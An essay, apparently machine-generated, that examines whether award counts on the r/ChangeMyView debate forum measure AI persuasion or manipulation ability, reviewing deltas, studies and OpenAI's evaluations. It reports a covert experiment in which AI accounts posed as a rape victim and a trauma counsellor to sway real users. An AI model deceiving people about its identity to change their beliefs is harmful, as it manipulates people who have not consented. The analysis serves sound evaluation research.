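# Forum-based persuasion scores as measures of AI manipulation capability

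## How a debate forum came to be used to score AI persuasion

A forum-based persuasion score uses posts and replies from an online debate forum to measure how convincing a piece of writing is. The forum is usually r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta", named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Researchers and AI companies have used these awards, or human grades and machine predictions that stand in for them, to judge the persuasiveness of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some have also treated the result as a sign of how dangerous a model is.

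That further step is a large one. A delta might record a real change of belief, or posters might award it as a courtesy because the forum's customs expect it. And a model that persuades willing debaters with good arguments may not be especially good at manipulating people.

### From post to delta

The forum opened in January 2013. It had about 211,000 subscribers when Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied it in *Winning Arguments* (2016), and 4 million members by the time OpenAI described it in the safety report for its o1 model (2024).

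A thread begins with the original poster, who puts a view in the title after the letters "CMV:" and gives reasons underneath. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, reprint the forum's conditions. The reasoning must run to at least 500 characters. The poster must personally hold the view, must be open to changing it, and must be available to start talking with repliers within three hours. So playing devil's advocate is out, and so is posting a rant and leaving. (The moderators didn't have all of these rules in place at the start, as Tan and colleagues point out, so the earliest deltas come from a somewhat looser forum.)

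Anyone with a Reddit account can then reply. A direct reply to the post has to challenge at least one aspect of the view, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. People commenting further down the thread can also agree with the poster or argue among themselves. The other rules for commenters, listed in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), forbid rudeness, empty comments, and accusing anyone of arguing in bad faith. A replier who suspects that the poster never intended to change their mind is supposed to raise it privately with the moderators.

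When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it, types "!delta" or the Δ symbol, and explains what changed. The rule that Koshy and colleagues reproduce requires this explanation "so we know it's genuine". It also bans sarcastic deltas, joke deltas and "super-upvote" deltas, the kind a user might give to a comment they merely enjoyed.

Users who have acknowledged a change of view are also supposed to award a delta, and moderators can remove a comment for failing to. The change can be small. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by University of Zurich researchers of their experiment on the forum, gives the example of a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. The poster gave one delta with thanks for help in considering "factors that I previously ignored", and another to someone who argued for raising all teachers' pay. Both count as full deltas,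 although the poster didn't explicitly give up the original proposal in either message.

The explanations have some substance. In *What Gets Echoed?*, Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 explanations, which averaged around 80 words. For example, one poster who thought that most chart musicians were bad wrote that they had never really looked at music as serving different purposes, which was the point the winning commenter had made about dancing and dinner parties. But about 60% of the words in a typical explanation had already appeared in the original post or the winning comment. A poster who took the argument in might repeat that many words, but so might one who only paraphrased it, which takes little effort.

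A program called DeltaBot monitors the forum for deltas, posts a confirmation of each one, and adds it to the recipient's total. The total appears beside the commenter's username and on a public leaderboard, the "deltaboard", which The Next Web (2019) described as one of the ways the forum turns healthy conversation into a game. *Venire* (2024), a study of moderation software, explained deltas to newcomers as "a point system". Any user can give a delta, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters, which is sensible if the question is whether the person who held the view gave it up.

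Human moderators judge whether a delta is sincere. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that they removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. A third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. The moderators seem to spend little of this effort on deltas. Koshy and colleagues examined three months of moderation records from 2021, covering 441,000 comments, and found that cases under the delta rule were fairly uncommon and rarely ended in removal. This may be because nearly all deltas are honest, or because dishonest ones are hard to spot, since a polite explanation looks the same whether or not the writer believes it.

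### How the awards became data

The forum's moderators saw its research value early. In July 2015 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had been complaining about the lack of research on debating tactics, printed a letter from one of them. Econlib's *Change My View* (2015) reproduces the letter, in which the moderator explained the delta system and offered "a tabulation of thousands of debates".

The following year Tan and colleagues published a corpus of every discussion they could collect from January 2013 to August 2015, about 20,600 threads containing 1.26 million posts and replies. They chose the forum for reasons that still explain most of its appeal. Several people try to change the same person's mind about the same stated view, so a researcher can compare a reply that worked with one that didn't while holding the audience and the topic fixed. The person whose view is being challenged labels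 the particular comments that changed it, whereas an ordinary opinion poll would show only that someone had changed their mind. Other debate sites had some of these features, but not all of them.

Their study looked for differences between winning and losing replies, and many later studies used the same data or newer data from the forum. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, had AI agents propose and test their own hypotheses about what makes a counterargument persuasive. *I understand your perspective* (June 2026), a study of persuasion by language models, also draws on the forum.

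### Why AI developers wanted a number

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a Preparedness Framework, its plan for tracking catastrophic risks from its own models. One of the risk categories was persuasion, meaning convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Each category received a rating from "low" to "critical". According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it was rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it was rated "high" or below. The same article quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence.

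A scheme like this needs a measurement to determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made that decision (OpenAI, 2025). The word "superhuman" also requires a human baseline. ChangeMyView supplied thousands of real opinions to argue against, along with human replies for comparison. OpenAI used these to build a test in which outside readers graded human and AI replies to old posts, and it rated o1 "medium" for persuasion partly on the results.

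In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track three areas of capability, dropping persuasion as a category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe gave Fortune (2025) a milder reading, that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its usage rules or leave it to society and regulators.

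The original reason for the score has therefore weakened, at least at the company that used it most formally. But people still drew strong conclusions from forum scores after the category was dropped. The Zurich researchers, who had covertly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, compared how often their models and human users earned deltas. They drew a much larger conclusion from these counts of "!delta" messages, which was that the best results were approaching "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks".

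### One thread, three scores

Three quite different measurements go by the name of persuasiveness on ChangeMyView, and an invented thread shows how far apart they can land.

A poster writes "CMV: city buses should be free." Four people reply directly, and sixteen more comments follow underneath. The poster gives one delta, to a short reply pointing out that fares pay for the evening service, and explains that free travel for children still seems right but the late buses matter more than the poster had realised. Later, a research team has a language model write a fifth reply to the same post that is never posted on the forum.

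| Reply | Delta | Outside readers' average grade (1 to 5) | Predicted chance of a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares pay for evening buses | Yes | 3.2 | 6% |
| Long reply with studies of fare-free cities | No | 4.4 | 11% |
| Story about overcrowding | No | 2.9 | 4% |
| Question about who would pay | No | 2.0 | 1% |
| AI-written reply, never posted | None possible | 4.0 | 9% |

The *award rate* is the share of comments, or of posts, that earned a delta. Here it is one in four for direct replies, one in twenty for all comments, and one in one for posts. The AI reply has no award rate because the poster never saw it.

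The *rater score* is a grade from people (or models) who don't hold the view being challenged. The AI reply outscores three of the four human replies. This puts it at the 75th percentile on OpenAI's measure, which is the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human one. The reply that changed the poster's view ranks third out of five.

The *predicted award* comes from software trained on old threads to predict which replies will win. In this case its prediction matches the readers' ranking and does not pick the actual winner. Tan and colleagues trained software on a version of this task, in which it had to pick which of two similar replies to a post had earned the delta. The Zurich team used a loosely similar method before posting, with a language model choosing the best of 16 draft replies in a knock-out tournament.

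Only the award rate involves the person whose opinion was at stake. Musi and colleagues found weak evidence that this matters in practice. They studied concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before disagreeing. Concessions were about equally common in winning and losing arguments on ChangeMyView, but in a set of Yahoo News comments labelled by outsiders, they were more common in the comments labelled persuasive. The evidence is weak because the two sites differ in many ways, and the Yahoo label covered any comment that showed an intent to persuade, whether or not it succeeded.

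The award rate means little unless one knows what the researchers counted. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, of which 38,165, or about 1%, earned a delta from the original poster. The same deltas come to about 7% of the comments that the poster answered. The human baseline in *Can AI Change Your View?* is 2.7%, but that is a share of direct replies, and a reply counts as a success if a delta appears anywhere in the conversation beneath it. None of these figures is wrong, but comparing a model's result on one basis with a human result on another could show a severalfold gap even if the two were equally persuasive.

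### From a delta to a claim about manipulation

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs or choices through any kind of communication. Rational persuasion gives reasons that the other person can inspect, while *manipulation* works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting their weaknesses. The boundary is open to dispute, but a frank argument about bus fares is rational persuasion and a fake testimonial is manipulation. OpenAI draws this distinction in its o1 report, which lists the ChangeMyView test under "argumentative reasoning" and reserves "manipulation" for a simulated game in which one model tries to con another out of money.

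*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, has good construct validity for weight but poor construct validity for health. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which a test resembles the real conditions to which people want to apply its result. A test can have one without the other, and this is probably the case with ChangeMyView. The Zurich researchers defended using a live forum on ecological grounds, arguing that laboratory studies rely on paid participants who know that someone is observing them. That is a fair criticism of laboratory studies, but it doesn't establish what a delta measures.

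To get from a delta to a conclusion about manipulation, one has to accept four inferences in turn:

1. *The award reflects a sincere change of belief.* The bus poster now thinks that fares matter, and didn't type "!delta" to be gracious or to bring a long argument to a pleasant end.
2. *The message caused the change.* Four people had argued with the poster by then. Maybe the studies of fare-free cities did most of the work and the comment about evening buses arrived at the right moment, or maybe the poster was wavering before anyone replied. Tan and colleagues were careful here, and declined to claim causal explanations for any of the patterns they found.
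3. *The same message would work beyond the forum.* ChangeMyView posters pick their own topic, declare in advance that they are open to changing their minds, and argue under moderators who keep things civil. Someone scrolling past a political advertisement, or asking a chatbot for advice, has agreed to none of that.
4. *The effect is evidence of a capacity to manipulate.* A model might earn its deltas with accurate facts about bus budgets, or with an invented story about being stranded at midnight. The poster who believes the story awards the same delta.

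Each of these inferences is a matter of degree, and a score that fails at the third or fourth could still be a decent measure of skill in argument. The rater score and the predicted award need another inference first, because no poster has responded to the text. They need evidence that the outside readers' 4.0 or the software's 9% is related to what the person who wanted free buses would have found convincing.

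## The view that an award records a real change of mind

The award rate avoids that extra step, because the poster did respond. The main argument for taking deltas at face value is that nobody is better placed than the poster to know whether their opinion changed. Posters also have to explain the change in front of the people who were arguing against them, and nobody pays them to do it. They usually don't know that anyone will study the award, so they have no reason to try to please a researcher.

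People's answers can change because they guess what the researcher or the audience wants, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Posters on ChangeMyView aren't answering a researcher, but they still have an audience, so they might award a delta out of politeness or for the sake of their reputation.

The scarcity of deltas also supports the view that they record real changes of mind. Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, examined over 100,000 comments on 500 of the forum's top posts and found about two deltas for every 400 comments. If a courteous comment were enough to earn a delta, deltas should be much more common.

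Malone (2017), reporting for NPR, described a poster called Liz Weeks who defended giving cash as a gift. People told Weeks that this was cold, but thirty-five pages of back and forth made no difference. Then someone accepted Weeks's account of what gifts are for and argued that cash can fail even on those terms, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks thought this was "a very good point", explained why, and gave a delta. This is only one case, but if deltas are sincere, posters across the forum should tend to reward arguments they hadn't already considered.

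### What separated winning replies from losing ones

Tan and colleagues developed their methods on 18,363 threads and kept 2,263 more recent ones for a final test. They paired each reply that had won a delta with the unsuccessful reply to the same post that had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two replies shared by the number that appeared in either, ignoring common words such as "the". If one reply has 100 such words, the other has 120, and they share 40, the similarity is 40 divided by 180, or 0.22.

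The study used only threads with at least ten challengers and dropped opening replies of under 50 words, which were often just clarifying questions. It also required at least three failed attempts before the poster's last comment, so that the poster had probably seen some of the arguments that didn't work. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

In one pair, the poster thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. The other reply, which won the award, asked the poster to imagine drivers doing 35 and 65 miles per hour on the same road, and pointed out that speed limits let drivers know what to expect from each other. Both objections are reasonable.

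Both replies in a pair are written to the same poster on the same topic, so any consistent difference between winning and losing replies must come from the replies themselves or from how they reached the poster.

Tan and colleagues found that winning replies were longer, linked to more outside sources, used calmer language, and had more paragraphs and bullet points. They also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". But the most useful predictor was how a reply's wording related to the original post. Winning replies used more content words that the poster hadn't used, while staying closer to the poster's use of function words. New content words are a rough sign of new information or a new perspective, so one would expect winning replies to have more of them if posters were responding to arguments they hadn't thought of.

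The researchers then trained software to pick the winner in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Text given to the software | Accuracy from word count alone | Accuracy from overlap with the original post |
|---|---|---|
| Opening replies | 60% | 65% |
| Opening replies, cut to equal length | 50% | about 64% |
| Everything the challenger wrote in the exchange | 66% | about 71% |

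The middle row is the most informative. Cutting both replies to the same length makes word count useless as a predictor, but the overlap measures work almost as well as before. So posters weren't simply rewarding the longest reply or giving out deltas at random. The software still got about a third of the opening replies wrong. This doesn't show that the arguments mattered little, since Tan and colleagues measured style and word choice and did not judge the quality of the reasoning.

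In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) reanalysed the same corpus with a different matching rule. They kept only deltas that posters gave directly to an opening reply, and paired each winning reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Across 3,016 pairs, length, links and new vocabulary were again associated with success, with odds ratios of 1.46, 1.16 and 1.15 (1 would mean no association). These results therefore don't depend on one matching rule, but this isn't an independent replication because the posts come from the same 2013 to 2015 corpus. The findings about tone look less secure. Chen and colleagues found a slight advantage for assertive words like "certainly", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on hedging unless long replies just contain more of both.

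### What the matching leaves open

Two replies to the same post can still differ in who wrote them and when they arrived. In threads with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This held even among people who were new to the forum, so the advantage didn't come only from experienced debaters replying first. But arrival order can't explain most of the results, because it alone predicted the winner in only 54% of the training pairs.

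The matched pairs also credit the winning reply with the whole change, even if other replies had already half persuaded the poster.

A more basic limitation is that the winning reply in each pair is defined as the one that earned a delta. Comparing the pairs can show what kind of reply earns a delta, but not whether the poster's belief changed. A long, calm reply full of sources might earn one because it persuaded the poster, or because the poster wanted to acknowledge the effort.

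Some of the other patterns in the corpus make the thank-you explanation less likely. A little back and forth between a challenger and the poster went with a better chance of a delta, but after five replies from the challenger the chance was almost zero. At exactly five, about one challenger in 3,000 succeeded, and at six or more, none of the 129 did. If posters often used deltas to get out of a tiring argument politely, these are the conversations where they should have done it. (Some of these exchanges were presumably long because the poster wasn't convinced, so the evidence isn't as strong as it first looks.)

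Posters did not seem to award deltas just because many people disagreed with them. Deltas were more likely in threads with more challengers, but more challengers also bring a wider range of arguments. When Tan and colleagues compared branches of discussion with the same number of replies, those with a single challenger produced deltas more often than those with several.

### Trying to spot the persuadable posters

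Even on this forum, most posters don't change their minds. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of posts with at least ten replies from challengers ended without a delta from the poster. They wanted to know whether the other 30% could be identified in advance.

In a small pilot, people who read two original posts did no better than chance at picking the author who had later awarded a delta. Software trained on 10,743 posts and tested on 1,529 others did only slightly better. Its score of 0.54 means that, given one post from a persuadable author and one from a resistant author, it would rank them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

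Posters' word choice was weakly associated with whether they could be persuaded. Persuadable posters more often used "I", "help" and "please", while resistant posters more often used "we", "anyone", "nothing" and "wrong".

This near-failure affects how AI scores can be interpreted. Suppose an AI model answers one set of posts, humans answer another, and the model earns more deltas. The model may have argued better, or its posters may have been readier to change their minds. Researchers can't tell which by reading the posts or by adjusting for how they were written. It is safer to assign posts to the model or to humans at random.

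### Whether posters behave differently afterwards

At least some people who really change their minds should act differently later. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) checked whether posters moved to different Reddit communities.

The study followed about 29,000 people who had posted on ChangeMyView about social or political topics, and looked at their comments in 51 other communities, from r/Conservative to r/socialism. It counted someone as having "left" a community if they commented there in the year before their post but not in the year after, and as having "joined" if they commented there only in the year after. It then compared posters who had awarded a delta with posters who hadn't.

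Overall, posters who gave a delta weren't more likely to join or leave communities than those who didn't. But seven of the 51 communities did show a difference, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Posters who gave a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. If 20 in 100 of the other posters had left, for example, about 24 in 100 delta-givers would have. Reddit restricted and later banned this forum, which might account for some of the departures.

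The other six were mostly satirical communities, such as r/PoliticalHumor and r/LateStageCapitalism, and delta-givers were more likely both to join and to leave them. Some people may have been moving towards a political position while others were moving away from it, or delta-givers may simply have changed political humor forums more often.

Petruzzellis and colleagues also trained a model to predict which communities a person would join or leave, using only the text of their ChangeMyView post. Its top five guesses had an average precision of 0.20, close to the 0.23 achieved by a model that used the person's commenting history. This isn't good evidence that the change of opinion mattered, because everyone in this part of the study had awarded a delta, so it had no comparison with people who hadn't. Someone who posts about capitalism may well join or leave forums about capitalism whether or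 not they change their mind.

Posting on ChangeMyView at all had a larger effect. People who posted there were more likely to change communities afterwards than similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum (odds ratio 1.51). Perhaps people go to ChangeMyView when their politics are already unsettled.

The same explanation could apply to the seven communities. Nobody assigned which posters would be persuaded, so people who gave deltas may already have been changing their minds. In that case, a delta could be sincere even though the reply did little to change the poster's mind.

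I therefore count the study as weak evidence that awards are sincere. The overall null result isn't strong evidence against sincerity, because many real changes of mind are too narrow to affect where someone comments. The poster who decided that late buses mattered more than free fares, for example, would have no reason to leave any forum. The study also couldn't detect people who read a community without writing in it.

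### Whether an unfair test is a more realistic one

Researchers could avoid some of these problems in a laboratory, where they can assign messages at random and ask people directly what they think. The Zurich team chose a live forum because it considered laboratory settings artificial. Linch (2026) makes a more provocative argument in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

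The Zurich team's AI accounts lied about who they were. One pretended to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch agrees that this was unethical and unfair, but thinks the deception makes the test "much more ecologically valid". Someone who uses AI to help seize power, for example, won't ask for consent or make the model tell the truth. The protections that make a laboratory study acceptable therefore make it less like the misuse people are worried about.

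This seems right about the persuader. If a model has to be honest and its audience knows it's a machine, the test won't measure any advantage it could gain by lying or by passing as a person.

Linch also suggests that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do, because OpenAI's graders put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile and the Zurich experiment put its AI replies at about the 98th. But OpenAI's percentile compares individual replies, while the Zurich percentile compares the AI's average success rate with individual users' averages. Averages tend to vary less than single results, so a model with a modest advantage on each reply could rank far above most users. The gap might therefore have nothing to do with the live setting.

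The bigger difficulty is the audience. Unlike the target of a scam or a propaganda campaign, ChangeMyView posters have asked strangers to challenge them.

Priniski and Horne thought this objection was overstated, because two deltas in 400 comments is about as rare as changes of mind seem to be in everyday life. However, most of those comments are aimed at the same person, and the rate is much higher when counted by post. The poster gave a delta in about 30% of the busy threads that Tan and colleagues studied, and in about 47% of the posts in the data of Petruzzellis and colleagues. People seem to admit they were wrong in everyday arguments much less often than that.

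Second, they argued that posters were harder to persuade on social and moral issues, as one would expect of the general public. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which deltas were about as common on those issues as on lighter topics like films.

Priniski and Horne accept that ChangeMyView's users are unusually motivated to think about what they read. Psychologists distinguish between a central route to persuasion, where people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, where they respond to cues such as how confident or likeable the speaker seems. So the forum is a good place to study the central route, but a manipulator might prefer the peripheral one.

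So scores from the forum could overstate or understate an AI's ability to manipulate people elsewhere. The forum's posters are willing to change their minds, which should make persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. But they are also paying attention, and other commenters might challenge a false claim, which should make deception harder. The covert experiment had a realistic persuader but an unusual audience, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

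Linch doesn't treat the forum result as conclusive either, and places current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, mainly because its visible real-world effects seem smaller than the experiments would suggest.

### Small shifts that a delta misses

A poster can only give a delta or not give one, whereas opinions can move by any amount. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish between reversing a view, modifying it, and conceding that the other side has a good point. Any of these could earn the same delta, or none. They think the delta "almost certainly understates smaller doxastic shifts" (changes in belief). It's also likely to miss changes that people keep to themselves or that happen after the conversation ends.

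Some posters give a delta for a partial change of mind. The Next Web quotes one who gave a delta in a discussion of obesity because the reply addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking". Another poster might change their view much more and still decide it wasn't enough for a delta. Priniski and Horne suggested surveying users about how often they withhold a delta after changing their minds.

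Freeborn and colleagues treat their results as conservative because, they argue, the forum contains more persuasion than the deltas show. That is reasonable if almost all deltas are sincere. If posters give some deltas out of politeness and withhold others after really changing their minds, the total could be higher or lower than the number of real changes.

Because awards can miss small shifts, they can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose each model replies to 100 posters. The first moves every poster by 8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, but none of them thinks this deserves a delta. The second moves five posters by 60 points, earns a delta from each, and has no effect on the other 95. The second model's award rate is 5% and the first's is 0%, even though the first moved opinion by 8 points on average and the second by only 3. The first model is more troubling for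 anyone worried about AI nudging millions of voters.

A delta can't record movement in the wrong direction either. A reply that makes the poster more certain of their original view gets the same score as one they never read. Asking posters to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, as in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), would distinguish the two.

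## The view that an award records social performance

A private rating would also remove the audience. Posters give deltas in public, under their usernames, to people who may have spent an hour on a reply. They have already said they are open to changing their minds, so a poster who never concedes anything can look as if they only came to preach. Giving a delta makes them look fair-minded and requires only a short explanation.

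The forum's rules also support this view. Under the version that Musi and colleagues reprint, anyone who has "acknowledged/hinted" that their view has changed "in some way" should award a delta. Someone who writes "fair point, I hadn't thought of that" out of politeness has arguably hinted at such a change. The forum also treats changing one's mind as something to be proud of. Malone described the rule to NPR's listeners as planting a flag and letting everybody know.

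This view can be right even if posters aren't lying. They may feel that a good reply deserves recognition, and a delta is the recognition the forum counts. If so, deltas should depend partly on who wrote the reply and how gracious it was, whether or not it changed the poster's mind.

### Whether deltas bring more deltas

The forum displays commenters' award totals, so posters can see whether they are arguing with a newcomer or with someone who has won 200 times. If commenters with high totals win more often, the totals may be influencing posters, or these commenters may be better at arguing.

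Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Influence via Ethos*, tried to separate the two with a method that economists call an instrumental variable. It requires something that affects people's totals but has no other influence on whether they win today. They used the order in which people reply:

1. Late replies to a post win less often, because the poster is paying less attention and other people have already made many of the good arguments.
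2. Someone who tended to reply late in the past will therefore have a lower total than an equally skilled person who tended to reply early.
3. The researchers used each commenter's average past position to predict their total. This picks out the part of the total that came from timing.
4. They then compared commenters who had replied to the same post, to see whether the ones with higher totals because of timing were more likely to win.

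For example, suppose two people argue equally well, but one has usually replied second and has 15 deltas, while the other has usually replied twentieth and has 5. Both now reply to the post about free buses at about the same time, with similar arguments. If the person with more deltas keeps doing better in cases like this, the totals are probably the reason.

The researchers also adjusted for each commenter's past success rate, their position in the current thread, and the text of the reply. To adjust for the text, they trained neural networks to predict the other variables from the reply's wording and the post it answered, and then analysed only the variation the networks couldn't predict.

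They estimated that ten extra deltas raise the chance of winning another by 31% of the platform's average. *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* (Manzoor, 2020), a conference talk on the same project, gives that average as about 3.5%, so the chance would rise to about 4.6%. The talk gives a slightly smaller effect of 26%. Ten deltas is a big difference for most people, since the commenter had no more than one in at least half of the million or so exchanges. A commenter's delta total seemed to matter more when the reply was long, which makes sense if posters use it as a shortcut when there is a lot to read.

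The method works only if past timing has no other connection with winning today, which is hard to guarantee. A person's total is their success rate multiplied by their number of past debates. Once the researchers hold the success rate fixed, differences in the total largely reflect how often people debate, and frequent debaters may differ from others in many ways. Manzoor checked whether people improve with practice and found that they hardly did, which makes the problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

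### An experiment that hid the totals

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Between December 2020 and March 2021, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (*Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, 2022) hid the delta totals of about half of 19,965 commenters, randomly chosen, with the moderators' consent. The forum's software restored a total whenever the commenter won another delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to hide it again. To posters, these commenters looked as if they had never won a delta.

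| Deltas before the experiment | Commenters | Effect of hiding the total on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | −0.1 percentage points (not significant) |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | +1.2 percentage points |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 percentage points |
| Everyone | 19,965 | −0.1 percentage points (not significant) |

The result for people with 40 or more deltas fits the social view. Hiding their totals cut their success rate by 41%, from roughly 5.7% to 3.3%. But for people with 10 to 39 deltas, hiding the total raised the success rate by 84%, from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters see a middling total as a bad sign. They also found that posters rebutted more of what these commenters wrote when the total was visible. Still, it's strange that 15 deltas should look worse than none, and hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that extra deltas help.

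The evidence is also statistically weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers divided people into seven bands in advance and merged them into these three groups after seeing the results. Only two of the seven bands showed a significant effect (p = 0.036 and p = 0.019), and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests. High totals may well help the forum's best-known debaters, but the experiment found no detectable effect on commenters as a whole.

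Even a large effect wouldn't show that deltas are insincere. A poster who is more easily persuaded by someone with 200 deltas may be deferring to that person's status, but may also be trusting their good record, in which case the poster's belief really changes. The effect matters more for comparing award rates. If totals influence posters, the same text could earn more deltas when an established account posts it than when a new one does, so a comparison between AI and human accounts should allow for differences in their totals.

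### Why people seek deltas, and why they give them

Posters don't earn points for giving deltas, so the leaderboard and the totals can explain why people write replies but don't directly explain why posters reward them.

Boris Smus, writing on a personal blog, suspects that some commenters argue for things they don't believe just to collect deltas, and that some posters only want to practise defending a view they intend to keep. Even if this impression is right, neither habit would make deltas much less sincere. A poster can be persuaded by an argument the commenter doesn't believe, and a poster who is only practising will presumably give fewer deltas.

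Papakonstantinou and Horne (2023), in *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView*, compared people on the all-time leaderboard with equally active users who were less successful. The leaders were more likely to cite external evidence and to use moral reasoning. They also wrote longer comments and went back and forth with people more. If they are playing a game, they seem to be playing it by putting more work into their arguments. (Posters might be rewarding the visible effort, of course.)

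There is less evidence about why posters give deltas. For *Designing for Civil Conversations*, Jhaver, Vora and Bruckman (2017) interviewed 15 members about the design and social norms that make the community work. Interviews can reveal that a motive exists, but 15 of them can't show what share of deltas it explains. A poster who gave a delta to be polite also might not realise it or admit it to an interviewer.

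### Courteous replies and logical ones

The most striking evidence for the social view comes from Freeborn and colleagues, who studied 3,051 posts from the corpus published by Tan and colleagues. They had a language model describe the tactics in each reply in a word or two, then used the model to help sort the resulting phrases, over 1,700 in all, into ten strategies. They also had language models read part of each conversation and forecast whether it would end in a delta. They then fitted a statistical model to see which strategies were associated with deltas after controlling for these forecasts.

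| Strategy | What it includes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | Granting points, finding common ground | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | Acknowledging emotions, expressing gratitude | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | Quoting sources, showing expertise | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | Analogies, data, appeals to logic | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | Pointing out flaws, dismissing arguments | −0.37 |
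| Deflecting | Changing the topic, dismissing views | −0.48 |

A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with a higher chance of a delta. The signs are easier to interpret than the sizes because, in the model, a strategy's effect can depend on how promising the conversation already looked.

A later version of the paper gives the example of a poster who thought that a high salary in an unpleasant job was better than a lower salary in an enjoyable one. In a reply that failed, one commenter began by telling the poster that they hadn't properly counted happiness as a benefit. Another commenter, whose thread earned a delta, began by agreeing that more money does help up to a point. This commenter then argued that enjoying the work matters more beyond a comfortable income, and described turning down a better-paid offer.

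The two replies make almost the same argument, so someone who holds the social view could say that the poster was rewarding good manners. But only the second reply includes the point that there is a threshold, which the poster could accept without giving up what they already knew about being short of money.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the coefficients:

- The forecasts were poor. Even after the researchers rescaled them, both language models did slightly worse than the reference forecast, with skill scores of −0.03 and −0.02, where zero means a tie. Improving on these forecasts is therefore not much of an achievement.
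- The study didn't control for topic, reply length or position in the thread, so some of the +0.86 could come from the kinds of threads in which people make concessions. That might help explain why Musi and colleagues, who compared replies to the same posts, saw no such advantage, although they also used a narrower definition of concession.
- The order of events is unclear. When a poster starts to come round, the other person has more reason to be gracious, so a concession may sometimes be a sign that persuasion is already happening.
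- The label "logical reasoning" may cover replies that merely mention evidence. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and were happiest with the labels for concession and challenge.

The negative result for logic is the least convincing, because it is small and fits poorly with the finding that the forum's top persuaders cite more external evidence. It doesn't show that posters dislike good reasons.

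### How a concession could change a mind

Freeborn and colleagues argue that people interpret evidence through background beliefs, such as whether the speaker is trustworthy, and that conceding a point brings these beliefs closer together. They don't think their results show that deltas are only courtesy.

The later version includes a simple model of this. Let *P* be the disputed claim and *M* a background belief that affects how people interpret the evidence, such as "this person understands the problem". Suppose *P* is 60 percentage points more likely if *M* is true than if it is false. After hearing the same evidence, the commenter gives *M* a probability of 90% and the poster gives it 20%. Their disagreement about *P* is then 0.6 × 70, or 42 points. If a concession raises the poster's figure for *M* to 70%, the disagreement falls to 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. The poster's belief in *P* has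 moved 30 points, though the concession contained no new evidence about *P*.

This shows that courtesy and real persuasion are compatible, but not that deltas come about this way. Freeborn and colleagues accept that they can't rule out politeness as an explanation, but they argue that if only politeness mattered, establishing credibility should have helped too, because it is socially positive. This argument isn't very persuasive, since telling a stranger about one's expertise is not especially polite.

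A related explanation from psychology is that people often resist when they feel pushed, which is known as reactance. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, treats politeness as a way to reduce reactance. It cites meta-analyses of the "But You Are Free" technique, in which reminding people that they can refuse a request makes them more likely to agree to it. Agreeing to a request isn't the same as changing a belief, but these findings suggest that courtesy can affect what people decide as well as how grateful they sound.

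### Sharing the poster's values

Posters might also give deltas to people who seem to be on their side. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested whether deltas go to commenters who express values similar to the poster's.

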